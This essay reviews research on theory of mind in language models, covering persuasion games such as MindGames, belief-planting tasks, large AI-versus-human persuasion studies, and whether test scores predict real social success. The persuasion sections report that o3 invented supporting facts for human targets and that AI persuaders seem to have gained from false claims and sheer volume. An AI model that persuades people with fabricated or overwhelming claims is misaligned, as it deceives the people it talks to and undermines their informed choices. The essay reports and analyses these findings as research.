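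The results don't show how larger models would perform. They also show a problem with scoring one participant by another's actions, since a subject that lays a perfect false trail gets no credit if its partner ignores it. The windows task for children avoided this problem because the opponent always followed the child's pointing. Pairing each model with a partner as dependable as that opponent would show whether the model had chosen the right signals.

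## Language models as persuaders

Unlike the story tests, persuasion seems to require taking part in a conversation and changing what someone believes or wants in order to change what he does. Moore and colleagues based MindGames, a test of planning theory of mind, on this idea and gave it to adults and to o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. When the persuader had to find out what the target knew and wanted, o3 was much worse than people at persuading a programmed target, but at least as good as they were at persuading human targets. These results are compatible if it is possible to persuade people without understanding them.

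### How MindGames works

A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, such as three policies on AI. Each proposal increases, decreases or leaves unchanged three attributes, such as safety, development speed and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. It gives a proposal a point for every change it wants and takes one away for every change it doesn't want, counting only the facts it knows. At the start it lacks four of the nine. The persuader knows them all and can send eight messages of up to 300 characters each. (NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge*, a competition in deduction and coordination games, is a separate project.)

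The table adds details to an example from Moore and colleagues. The target likes all three attributes, and an asterisk marks the facts it doesn't know.

| Proposal | Safety | Development speed | Public trust | Score at the start | Score with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Increases* | No effect | 0 | 1 |
| B | No effect | Increases* | Increases* | 0 | 2 |
| C | Decreases* | Increases | No effect | 1 | 0 |

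The persuader wants A, but the target initially prefers C. If the persuader discloses only that A speeds up development, A and C tie at 1, and the target stays with C because it breaks ties in favour of its earlier choice. If she also discloses that C reduces safety, C falls to 0 and the target switches to A. But if she discloses everything, the target chooses B. In every game, the persuader can win by disclosing two of the missing facts, but loses if she discloses them all.

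In *revealed* games, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, so a single message can win. In *hidden* games, she has to find this out. A fact that helps with one target can hurt with another. If this target had disliked fast development, telling it that A speeds up development would have made A less attractive.

A persuader could also win by luck. Suppose she picks a fact at random *n* times, sometimes picking the same one again. Two of the nine facts are needed, two spoil the game, and the target already knows the other five. Her chance of never picking a spoiling fact is (7/9)ⁿ. If she avoids those two, she is picking from the remaining seven, so she misses a particular needed fact with probability (6/7)ⁿ and misses both with probability (5/7)ⁿ. Subtracting (6/7)ⁿ once for each needed fact counts the cases where she misses both twice, so the formula adds them back once:

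P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

This gives 2.5% for two picks, a peak of 0.221 × 0.340 = 7.5% for six, and 3.4% for twelve, because that many picks will probably include a fact that spoils the game. The formula assumes that revealing one spoiling fact always loses, which is slightly too strict for games like the one above, where the target will stay with A if it learns only one of B's advantages afterwards. Moore and colleagues used a more generous 10% for their first experiment.

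### A target that only facts can move

In the first experiment, the target was a bot. It accepted every fact it was told as true and answered questions about its knowledge and preferences, but it volunteered no information and ignored rhetoric. GPT-4o identified the facts and questions in each message, and a fixed rule determined the bot's choice. o3 played about 200 games in each condition. Moore and colleagues compared it with 124 adults from an earlier study, who had played 202 hidden and 199 revealed games.

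| Persuader and condition | Games won | Questions per game | Facts disclosed per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3, hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People, revealed | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3, revealed | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |

People won significantly more of the hidden games than o3 did, while o3 won significantly more of the revealed games. o3 won 6% of the hidden games, which was not significantly different from the 10% allowed for guessing. It did about as well as someone who disclosed five different facts at random, who would win 10 times in 126, or 7.9%.

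In one of these games, o3 opened by telling the bot that proposal A would speed up the development of language models and increase public trust. It didn't ask how the bot felt about these effects until its fourth message, and the bot disliked both. o3 then claimed, using made-up numbers, that the proposals' effects on safety were much larger than their other effects, but the bot ignored this. A person who won a hidden game first asked what the bot was choosing and what it liked and disliked, and then needed only two messages of facts.

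The earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2025), found a similar pattern with o1-preview, an older reasoning model. The model won 78% of revealed games, but its win rate in hidden games was 11 percentage points lower than people's. In hidden games, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. People's win rate rose during the conversation, from zero after one message to 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth. The language models did about as well with one message as with eight.

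### Causal and associative styles

Moore and colleagues conclude that people and o3 have different styles of theory of mind. The researchers think people understand how beliefs and desires cause choices, so people look for what they don't know about the target and then intervene precisely. They think o3 instead relies on associations between what it can observe and what tends to persuade. They argue that associations are enough in revealed games, where a persuader can match the target's likes to the available facts.

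They are right that a simple rule is enough in revealed games. The persuader should disclose every fact that makes her proposal look better, or another proposal look worse, given the target's likes and dislikes, and withhold the rest. Each fact changes the score of one proposal, so each disclosure can only improve her proposal's position. If any selection of facts can win, this one will. In the example, she discloses only the two facts about A's speed and C's safety.

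However, the persuader can also win hidden games with the same rule once she has asked, "What do you like and dislike?" Moore and colleagues say that she must also find out what the target knows, but she doesn't need to, because repeating a fact the target already knows does no harm. A hidden game therefore adds only one question, which she must be patient enough to ask before disclosing anything. Thinking to ask it does take some theory of mind, since she has to realise that the target may not want what she wants. But she can then win without working out how each disclosure would change the target's mind. A win is therefore weaker evidence of planning theory of mind than Moore and colleagues suggest, and o3's failure is weak evidence that it has no causal understanding.

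Four variants of the hidden game in the earlier study help show what the language models lacked. Each model played 20 games of each variant. In one, the instructions described the target as an automated system instead of another player. In another, they suggested asking the target about its preferences, which did not reliably help. When the researchers showed o1-preview an example of a perfectly played game, its success rate rose from about 20% to 60%. When they made it choose each move from a menu of questions and disclosures, it won 80% of games, about the same share as in revealed games.

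So o1-preview could use what it learned about a target, but usually did not try to learn it. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions in every variant but did not win more games, so they apparently could not use the answers. Moore and colleagues did not run these variants with o3. When discussing their later experiments, they suggest that the game requires two abilities, finding out about the target and working out what to tell it, and that o3 is good only at the second. This distinction explains the results of the first experiment better than a contrast between causal and associative styles.

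The human results also fit the two styles poorly. If people have a causal model of the target and lack only the details, showing them the details should help. But they won 22% of revealed games and 29% of hidden ones, a difference that was not significant, and they kept asking about information already on the screen. The researchers reran the revealed games later because of an error, so the two groups may have differed. Players had to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many did not fully take in the instructions. Some people never won and others won every time, so probably a minority understood the game and could win it in either condition. If so, the averages are weak evidence of how people in general think.

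Moore and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for o3's failure:

- *Planning.* o3 may have been bad at planning over several turns, or at remembering what it had learned. This is plausible, since a hidden game rewards a persuader who holds information back until she has asked her questions. The menu may have helped o1-preview by turning a long plan into a series of small choices.
- *An unnatural partner.* People usually volunteer information, and language models learn mostly from people's conversations. The bot was unhelpful by comparison. But its stock reply to messages without facts or questions said that it would answer questions about what it knew or liked, and the human players had to deal with the same bot.
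- *Errors in reading messages.* In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 disclosures and 3 of the 17 questions that a human rater had identified. Missing a disclosure could cost a persuader the game. However, GPT-4o also read the messages in revealed games, and o3 won most of those.

The 300-character limit on messages may have worsened the results in the earlier study. The game cut off anything longer, and in one published example o1-preview lost the end of a question.

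### Newer models that plant beliefs

There seem to be no published MindGames results for models newer than o3. The closest substitute is a test in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), in which a model has to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, rather than by persuading them in conversation. To give Sally a false belief about her marble, for example, the model could let her see the marble in the basket, send her out and move the marble to the box. Harder tasks require the model to give one character a belief about what another believes, or combine up to three such goals.

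For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goal had been achieved and asked the model what the characters believed. The table gives the percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed.

| Model | Produced the beliefs | Answered questions about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
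| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 84.1 |

The four models answered questions about equally well, but only GPT-5 produced the beliefs as well as it answered questions. It was also the only model that did better than the 40 human participants, whom Slater and colleagues had first screened with two simple tasks. In 74 cases GPT-5 produced the right beliefs but got at least one of the corresponding questions wrong. A question test would therefore have underestimated GPT-5 on those tasks and overestimated the other three models on many tasks.

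GPT-5's success shows that a language model can plan a series of actions to change what others believe, which is more than o3 showed in the hidden games. But as in the revealed games, the model doesn't need to ask questions, because it can work out what each character believes from what that character has seen. The characters also go wherever the model sends them, whatever they want. Slater and colleagues caution that models may have used shortcuts, and GPT-5's scores varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception. The result doesn't show whether GPT-5 or its successors would ask the MindGames bot what it likes.

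### Persuading people instead of a bot

In Moore and colleagues' second experiment, people replaced the bot as targets. The researchers told each target what to like and dislike, and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third experiment, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The second experiment had 152 participants and the third had 79, counting both persuaders and targets.

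| Targets and condition | People won | o3 won | Games (people, o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned values, hidden | 34% | 51% | 44, 43 |
| Assigned values, revealed | 35% | 66% | 62, 35 |
| Own values, hidden | 37% | 43% | 57, 23 |
| Own values, revealed | 54% | 94% | 48, 18 |

o3 did significantly better than people in the revealed games of both experiments, but not in the hidden ones. Seeing the target's mind again made no significant difference to people.

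The samples are small because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice, before any messages, did not fit his values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games in the second experiment and 224 of 370 in the third, including more than 70% of o3's. The 94% figure is 17 games out of 18. After correction for the number of hypotheses, o3's lead in those revealed games narrowly misses significance. With the excluded games included, this lead is clearly significant, and so is o3's lead in the hidden games of the third experiment. The exclusions therefore did not create o3's advantage over people, but they make its size uncertain.

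Moore and colleagues also worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as the human targets. In the hidden games with assigned values, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Most of the successes therefore did not depend on selecting the right facts. Human persuaders averaged 1.6 questions in these games, compared with 6.1 against the bot, and o3 averaged 0.4, compared with 4.7.

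Human targets were easier to persuade than the bot, partly because they volunteered what they knew and wanted. When two proposals seemed equally good, they could also go along with the persuader without losing anything, whereas the bot stuck to its earlier choice. With assigned values, they made the same choice the bot would have made in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%, so they were not simply choosing badly.

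o3 also invented details. In a game about school lunches, it told one target that dietitians had helped to draft its preferred plan. In a game about ocean energy, it said that 2% of a project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. Nothing in the game supported either claim. The bot would have ignored such embellishments, but human targets asked follow-up questions about them.

Moore and colleagues' analysis gives little support to their suggestion that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information. With assigned values, o3 kept its advantage after they adjusted for message length and the number of facts disclosed, and longer messages were associated with less success. But o3's messages averaged about 250 characters and people's about 85, so there were few messages of similar length to compare.

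### Winning by volume

A much larger study supports the flooding explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. AI moved people's ratings 8.2 points more than ordinary recruits did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions.

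The debaters presumably had no trouble understanding that other people have beliefs and desires, yet they lost. A persuader's success is therefore a poor measure of how well she understands other minds, because other abilities can matter more. Here, the most important one seems to have been producing a lot of information quickly. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its methods.

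The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. But the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, and shorter messages also leave less room to respond to what a listener has said. Listeners rated the slower AI 6.8 points lower out of 100 on how understood they felt, but about 11.8 points lower on both the quality of its arguments and how much they had learned.

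Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims might persuade more people because each adds a little, because the number makes a case look strong, or because at least one is more likely to matter to the listener. If the last reason is right, a persuader can make many claims instead of finding out what matters to the listener. A child who may give a father only one argument for buying a rabbit has to know that he is worried about bites, but a model can give 37 arguments without knowing his worries. This strategy fails against the MindGames bot, which is unusual in choosing another proposal if the persuader tells it everything.

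The researchers had also chosen the AI's strategy before the conversations began, by instructing it to persuade with information. In the fourth experiment, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual donations to Save the Children achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude may have adapted the strategy to each participant, but the result doesn't show that it needed to do so to raise donations.

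Human persuaders did not seem to do better when they paid more attention to their listeners. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or questions and listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Some of AI's effect on people's political attitudes lasted, so they were not just agreeing out of politeness. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, by which time the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

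*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had already found, in 91,000 conversations, that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A test that records only whether listeners change their minds cannot show whether the persuader chose facts well or just used many of them. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) therefore also measures how much relevant information each message adds to what the model has already said.

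Knowing the listener can still help, though *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that AI messages were significantly more persuasive when they suited the reader's psychological profile, but in 2025 Hackenburg's group found only small effects from personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals tailored to the recipient, tailored to someone else, or written for anyone. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more than general ones in only one of two studies, while those tailored to someone else did worst in both.

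A persuader who tailors her message may therefore do worse than if she had not tailored it, if she misjudges the listener. Some designers make judging the listener a separate step. The system in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) first classifies the listener as unwilling, uncertain or willing, and then infers the belief behind that attitude. As with the menu that helped o1-preview, the designers decide when the model should think about the other person.

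## Whether observer scores predict success with real people

If observer tests measure an ability that people use in daily life, those who do well on them should deal better with other people. Researchers usually check this by correlating people's test scores with how helpful or popular they are, or with how well a conversation goes.

### Kindness and popularity

Imuta, Henry and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children with higher theory-of-mind scores also tended to help, cooperate with and comfort others more. The correlation was 0.19. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, then out of every 100 children with above-average theory of mind, the number who are also above average in kindness is

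100 × (1/2 + arcsin(r)/π)

which is 56 when r is 0.19. With no relationship it would be 50. The correlation was about the same whether or not the test involved false beliefs, and slightly higher among children aged six or over.

*Meta-Analysis of Theory of Mind and Peer Popularity* (2015) found the same overall correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and popularity, across 20 studies with a total of 2,096 children. The correlation was 0.30 for girls and 0.12 for boys, which by the same calculation means 60 out of 100 girls and 54 out of 100 boys.

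These figures probably understate the true relationship, because random errors in measurement weaken a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If the reliabilities of the two measures were 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.29 would appear as 0.19. But even with a correlation of 0.29, only 59 of 100 children who scored above average on the test would be above average in kindness, so a child's test score would still be a poor guide to how she treats people.

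The correlations also don't show what causes what. Popular children get more practice at dealing with others, and children who speak well may do better both on story tests and in the playground. Kindness is also an imperfect measure of social understanding, since someone who understands people well can exploit them or decline to help. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* reports an experiment in which a stranger asked participants for help with an optional extra task. Better theory of mind went with more helping among children but less among adolescents.

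### Tests that disagree with one another

Combining many studies in this way assumes that different theory-of-mind tests measure much the same thing. Kate Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay checked this in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* (2019) by giving various tests to preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults. In each group, people who did well on one test were hardly more likely than others to do well on the rest.

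For example, *Empirical Failures of the Claim* compares Happé's Strange Stories with Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a popular test in which people choose the word that best describes the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between the two tests was only 0.089.

Tests for adults have further problems. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2023) reviewed 273 studies that used 75 measures. Many of the measures were so easy that adults scored near the maximum. Researchers seldom reported whether their measures were reliable or valid, and correlations among the measures were inconsistent.

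Tests that measure a single ability can still correlate weakly if some are harder than others. Yeung and colleagues cite a study in which 79% of children aged seven and a half to eleven and a half understood that a character was hiding his feelings. Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues, in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*, report that 41% of children in this age range passed a test of sarcasm. Suppose that every child who understood sarcasm also understood hidden feelings. The correlation between passing one test and passing the other would still be only

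(0.41 − 0.79 × 0.41) / √(0.79 × 0.21 × 0.41 × 0.59) = 0.43

Differences in difficulty therefore explain why the correlations are well below 1, but not why they are close to 0. Either the tests contain a lot of random error or they draw on different skills, such as knowing the right word for an expression and working out why someone told a lie.

This complicates any comparison between observer and participant tests. Someone who does well on the Strange Stories and badly in conversation might also have done badly on a different observer test. To show that taking part explains the gap, a researcher would need evidence that observer tests correlate more strongly with one another than with participant tests.

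### Conversations between strangers

Morrison, DeBrabander and colleagues (2020), in *Social Cognition, Social Skill, and Social Motivation Minimally Predict Social Interaction Outcomes*, compared test scores with ratings of real conversations. They asked 67 autistic and 58 non-autistic men to spend five minutes getting to know a stranger. In some pairs both men were autistic, in some neither was, and the rest were mixed. Each man then rated his partner and the conversation. He also took tests of recognising faces and emotions, and a theory-of-mind test with 16 short videos in which characters lie or are sarcastic.

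The autistic men scored lower than the non-autistic men on the video test (an average of 52.1 out of 64, compared with 56.0), and their partners rated them less favourably. The lower scores do not seem to explain the less favourable ratings. Among the autistic men, the correlation between test scores and partners' ratings of the conversation was −0.004, although partners did think the higher scorers were smarter (0.35). When Morrison and colleagues combined the three tests into one score, it had no overall effect on any of 11 ratings.

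They did find that non-autistic men with higher combined scores gave better ratings to their conversations with autistic partners. The autistic partners did not share this view, and found these men more awkward than lower scorers. Morrison and colleagues think their strict 1% significance threshold makes a chance result unlikely here. However, their main analyses contain 396 tests of whether theory of mind, social skill or the desire for friends affected a rating, either alone or in combination with who was autistic. About four of these should pass the threshold by chance, and only five did.

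The lack of a relationship is not conclusive either. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect modest effects. Five minutes of small talk may also be as undemanding as ordering from a waiter. And the ratings mostly measure whether someone made a good impression, which a person could fail to do even if they understood their partner perfectly.

In 2012, Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, proposed that such difficulties often come from both people in an interaction rather than from one of them. He called this the *double empathy problem*. Autistic people may struggle to understand non-autistic people, who also struggle to understand them.

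Suppose people in two groups each read members of their own group correctly 80% of the time and members of the other group 50% of the time. If all the characters in a test belong to the first group, members of the second will score lower, although they are no worse at understanding people in general. A researcher who relied on the test would be right to expect trouble in conversations between the groups. But it would be a mistake to blame only the second group, or to expect the same trouble when two of its members talk to each other.

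Some evidence supports Milton's view. Morrison and colleagues cite research by Catherine Crompton and others in which autistic adults communicated more effectively and had better rapport with one another than with non-autistic adults. *I see you, you see me* describes a study that used pauses, turn-taking and other features of speech to identify whether someone talking to a non-autistic researcher was autistic, with 89% accuracy. It adds that such differences take another form when two autistic people talk. But the autistic men in Morrison's sample also rated autistic partners less favourably than non-autistic ones, which would be surprising if a mismatch between partners were the whole problem.

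### People working with AI

Theory of mind may also help people work with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) used data on 667 people to separate their ability to solve problems alone from their ability to do so with a language model. GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI but no better alone, so greater general ability probably doesn't fully explain their advantage.

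Riedl told Northeastern University that these people got better answers because of how they wrote their prompts. Some participants asked the chatbot to help with "this question" without saying what the question was. Others said they were bad at maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a twelve-year-old.

These examples of perspective-taking come from messages in the conversations with the AI, so a score based on them would measure what people do as participants. It would not show that someone who answers questions about Sally correctly will work well with a chatbot. People may also learn to write good prompts by using chatbots, much as Grace could learn by habit which words work on Harold.

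*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the same study to argue that people did not just hand their questions over to the AI. If they had, they should have benefited only on questions the AI could solve by itself. But the people who benefited most on those questions also tended to benefit most on questions it could not solve (correlation 0.80). The paper also reports that access to AI gave no benefit to people with a theory-of-mind score of zero, but the interval around its estimate of −0.07 runs from −0.84 to 0.70, which is too wide to rule out a benefit.

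The 29-point gain is relative to people working alone, and the AI alone might have done as well. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis found that people working with AI do not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone.

Westby and Riedl (2023), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, also measured theory of mind from what participants did, in 29 teams of five people who solved a problem by text chat. Their measure predicted how well both individuals and teams performed. The first quarter of a team's messages accounted for about 8% of the variation in final team performance, whereas a correlation of 0.19 accounts for 3.6% (0.19²) of the variation in children's kindness. The outcomes are too different for a strict comparison, and 29 teams is a small sample, but a measure taken from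 the interaction itself has the advantage of recording how people treat their actual partners.

### Raising a model's test scores

None of these correlations can show whether someone who improved her test score would then get on better with people. Researchers can test this more directly with a language model, because they can raise its score and see what else changes. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, did so with four methods that other researchers had developed for story tests:

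- *Foresee and reflect:* a prompt tells the model to consider what might happen next before it answers.
- *Perspective-taking:* a prompt tells it to work out what the other person knows before it answers.
- *Supervised fine-tuning:* the model trains on stories with the correct answers.
- *Reinforcement learning:* the model trains by receiving rewards for good answers.

Gong and colleagues applied all four methods to Llama-3.1-8B and all except reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. They rewrote the prompts to suit conversation and replaced the main character's name in the training stories with "I". The models then worked with simulated users on exam questions, computer code and documents, and gave support in simulated conversations about mental health and other troubles. Finally, 100 people compared the models' replies.

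The table shows how each method changed a model's score. The story test is a version of Hi-ToM. The story and exam columns are in percentage points, and the two support columns are in points on ratings that averaged about 7.4 before any changes. The last column gives the percentage of rounds in which people ranked the model's reply first.

| Model and method | Story test | Exam questions | Mental health support | Emotional support | Ranked first |
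|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unchanged | – | – | – | – | 21.9 |
| Foresee and reflect | +1.67 | +0.25 | +0.21 | +0.18 | 29.1 |
| Perspective-taking | +2.34 | −0.55 | +0.21 | +0.06 | 26.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +2.95 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.11 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | – | – | – | – | 19.2 |
| Foresee and reflect | +5.25 | −0.40 | +0.02 | +0.05 | 23.8 |
| Perspective-taking | +4.00 | −1.53 | +0.12 | +0.08 | 23.2 |
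| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.58 | −1.76 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 22.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | not reported | −0.57 | +0.01 | −0.06 | 11.3 |

No method produced a significant improvement on exam questions, coding or document editing. The study could have missed small improvements. With 100 coding tasks, a model that passed half would have to pass about a dozen more for the difference to be significant. But most of the changes were for the worse, so there is little sign that the study missed a benefit. More importantly, these tasks may not need much theory of mind. A physics question has the same answer whoever asks it, so a model can help without working out what the user believes.

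Supportive conversation should depend more on understanding the user. All three methods raised GPT-4o's scores on it, though not every gain was significant. The largest gains were in listening, which rose from 6.77 to 7.26 with the perspective-taking prompt, and in empathy, which rose from 6.52 to 6.91. These gains may not come from better theory of mind. The "foresee and reflect" prompt also included an instruction to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could raise empathy ratings on its own.

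Training Llama on stories with reinforcement learning raised its score on another story test, ToMi, from 60.5% to 80.6%, but lowered its ratings for ethical conduct by 0.35 points in one set of support conversations and 0.40 in the other. Supervised fine-tuning on stories also lowered these ratings significantly.

ToMi was the only story test with a large reported gain. The gains on Hi-ToM were between 2 and 5 points, and the perspective-taking prompt slightly lowered both models' scores on ToMi. Most of the methods therefore produced little improvement that could have carried over to conversation. The results are good evidence against using these methods to make an assistant more helpful, but weaker evidence that a large improvement in theory of mind would not help.

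### What the users noticed

Half of the 100 participants compared versions of GPT-4o, and half compared versions of Llama. Each participant picked a problem that mattered to them, such as a breakup, trouble sleeping or a crisis at work, and had three rounds of conversation about it. In each round, participants ranked replies from all the versions without knowing which version wrote each one, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

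The average ranks were nearly the same. For GPT-4o they ran from 2.43 for perspective-taking to 2.56 for supervised fine-tuning, with the unchanged model at 2.53. For Llama they ran from 2.88 for perspective-taking to 3.09 for the unchanged model. Gong and colleagues measured agreement among participants with Kendall's W, which is 0 if their rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. It was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. To test whether such a figure could arise by chance, researchers calculate

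χ² = n(k − 1)W

where n is the number of participants and k the number of versions they ranked. For GPT-4o this gives 50 × 3 × 0.0152 = 2.3, well below the 7.8 needed for significance. W would have had to reach about 0.05. The study was therefore large enough to detect a fairly weak shared preference, but not a very slight one.

Agreement may have been low because people wanted different things, rather than because they saw no difference between the versions. Some participants liked sympathy before advice, while others found it long-winded and preferred a short list of things to do. But a model that understood each user should have given both groups what they wanted, and both would then have ranked it highly. Since no version won general approval, none seems to have adapted to people much better than the rest.

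Participants described failures that a story test would miss. Some complained that the models offered solutions without first asking questions, or repeated advice they had already tried. Several who had said only that they felt down thought it was "overkill" to direct them to a crisis line.

The study could not show whether any version learned about its users over time. The conversations lasted only three rounds, and because each continued from the participant's favourite reply, a version often had to follow up on another version's reply. Most participants probably never had a whole conversation with a single version. Gong and colleagues did not repeat the coding and exam tasks with real users because they considered the simulations reliable enough.

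### Predicting the user's reply

An assistant, unlike a model answering a story test, needs to predict how its user will react to what it is about to write. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do this. The model drafts a reply, predicts the user's response and revises the draft until it expects the user to be satisfied or runs out of attempts. The user sees only the last version. During training, a simulated user responds to every draft, including the discarded ones, so the model can learn from all its predictions.

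The model solved 79.6% of maths problems with the simulated user, compared with 74.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also improved at coding and writing. Training it to predict responses reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that predicting the effects of her own next move can help a participant. Grace also needs to predict such effects when she plans how to influence Harold.

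However, Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the model with the same simulated user, so it may have learned patterns specific to that simulator. Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations and know what each user wants, but real users can be vague, change their minds or give up. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports a simpler experiment with real people, which recruited 300 workers for a game. A person and an AI, each in a separate environment, had to reach matching goals, either both red stars or both green triangles. People scored higher with an AI that considered their beliefs about its intentions than with one that considered only their behaviour.

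Gong and colleagues' participants wanted more questions, but Zeng and colleagues found that encouraging their model to ask more lowered its scores in maths, coding and writing. A model should ask when it lacks information that only the user has. Ambig-SWE, a set of programming tasks whose instructions leave out important details, tests whether coding agents ask for those details. An agent could do this without understanding its user by asking questions before every task, so researchers also need to know how often it asks when the instructions are complete.

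## Designing an evaluation that separates prediction from action

A language model competing with Sally for the marble might correctly say that she didn't see Anne move it, then run straight to the box and show her where it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* offers three possible explanations for mistakes of this kind:

1. *The model lacks the ability.* It may have picked the right answer because of how the question was worded, without any grasp of Sally's belief that it could use in the contest.
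2. *The model has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted.* It works out what Sally believes only when someone asks.
3. *The belief doesn't steer the action.* The model represents Sally's belief while it plays, but chooses its move without it.

Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by changing what the model reads or writes before it acts. A reminder to consider what Sally knows should help a model that can infer this but doesn't use the ability, and should do little for a model that lacks it. This test works only if the reminder doesn't contain the answer. In SimpleToM, showing models their own answers about a character's belief helped far more than general advice, but it also included that belief in the prompt.

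Researchers can also make the model predict Sally's move before it chooses its own. If it then plays better, as GPT-4 did with a partner who took turns, it could probably already predict the other player's moves but wasn't using those predictions to choose its own.

A third control gives the model the true answer. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) does this in two of its five tasks by stating what the other person knows, for example that Kyle knows the window is broken. In the marble contest, researchers could tell the model what Sally believes, or also where she will look. If it plays well only when told where she will look, it has trouble predicting her behaviour from her belief. If it plays badly even then, it has trouble playing the contest itself, like the model that knew its partner's next move and still lost to a simple learning program.

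Reminders and predictions cannot separate the second explanation from the third. A model that writes "Sally will go to the basket" can then read that sentence before it moves. Writing it may have led the model to represent Sally's belief for the first time, or the model may have already represented her belief and the sentence gave that belief a new way to influence its choice. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out which happened.

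### Changing a belief inside the model

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a simple decoder to read facts from them, such as where Sally thinks the marble is. If the decoder succeeds while the model is playing without a reminder, the second explanation becomes less likely. But the decoder might have computed Sally's belief from other information in the activations. A stronger test is to change the activations so that they represent a different belief and see whether the model's move changes too.

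Researchers have done this with story tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which decoders could separately read a character's belief and the true state of the world from models' activations. Pushing the activations in the directions the decoders had found changed the models' answers. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) raised a small model's score on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7% by pushing its activations towards those that went with correct answers, though this was still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. In both studies the model was an observer, so neither shows whether a represented belief affects how a model plays.

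In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) changed models' activations during games. In the simplest game, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. They trained a decoder to read the opponent's strategy from the model's activations just before it moved, then pushed the activations towards a different strategy. They compared the resulting choices with those the model made when the opponent actually used that strategy. The push brought the two sets of choices closer together in about 70% of trials, where chance would be 50%. In a version of poker, pushing one of the three models towards believing that its opponent held a higher card worked about half the time, no better than chance.

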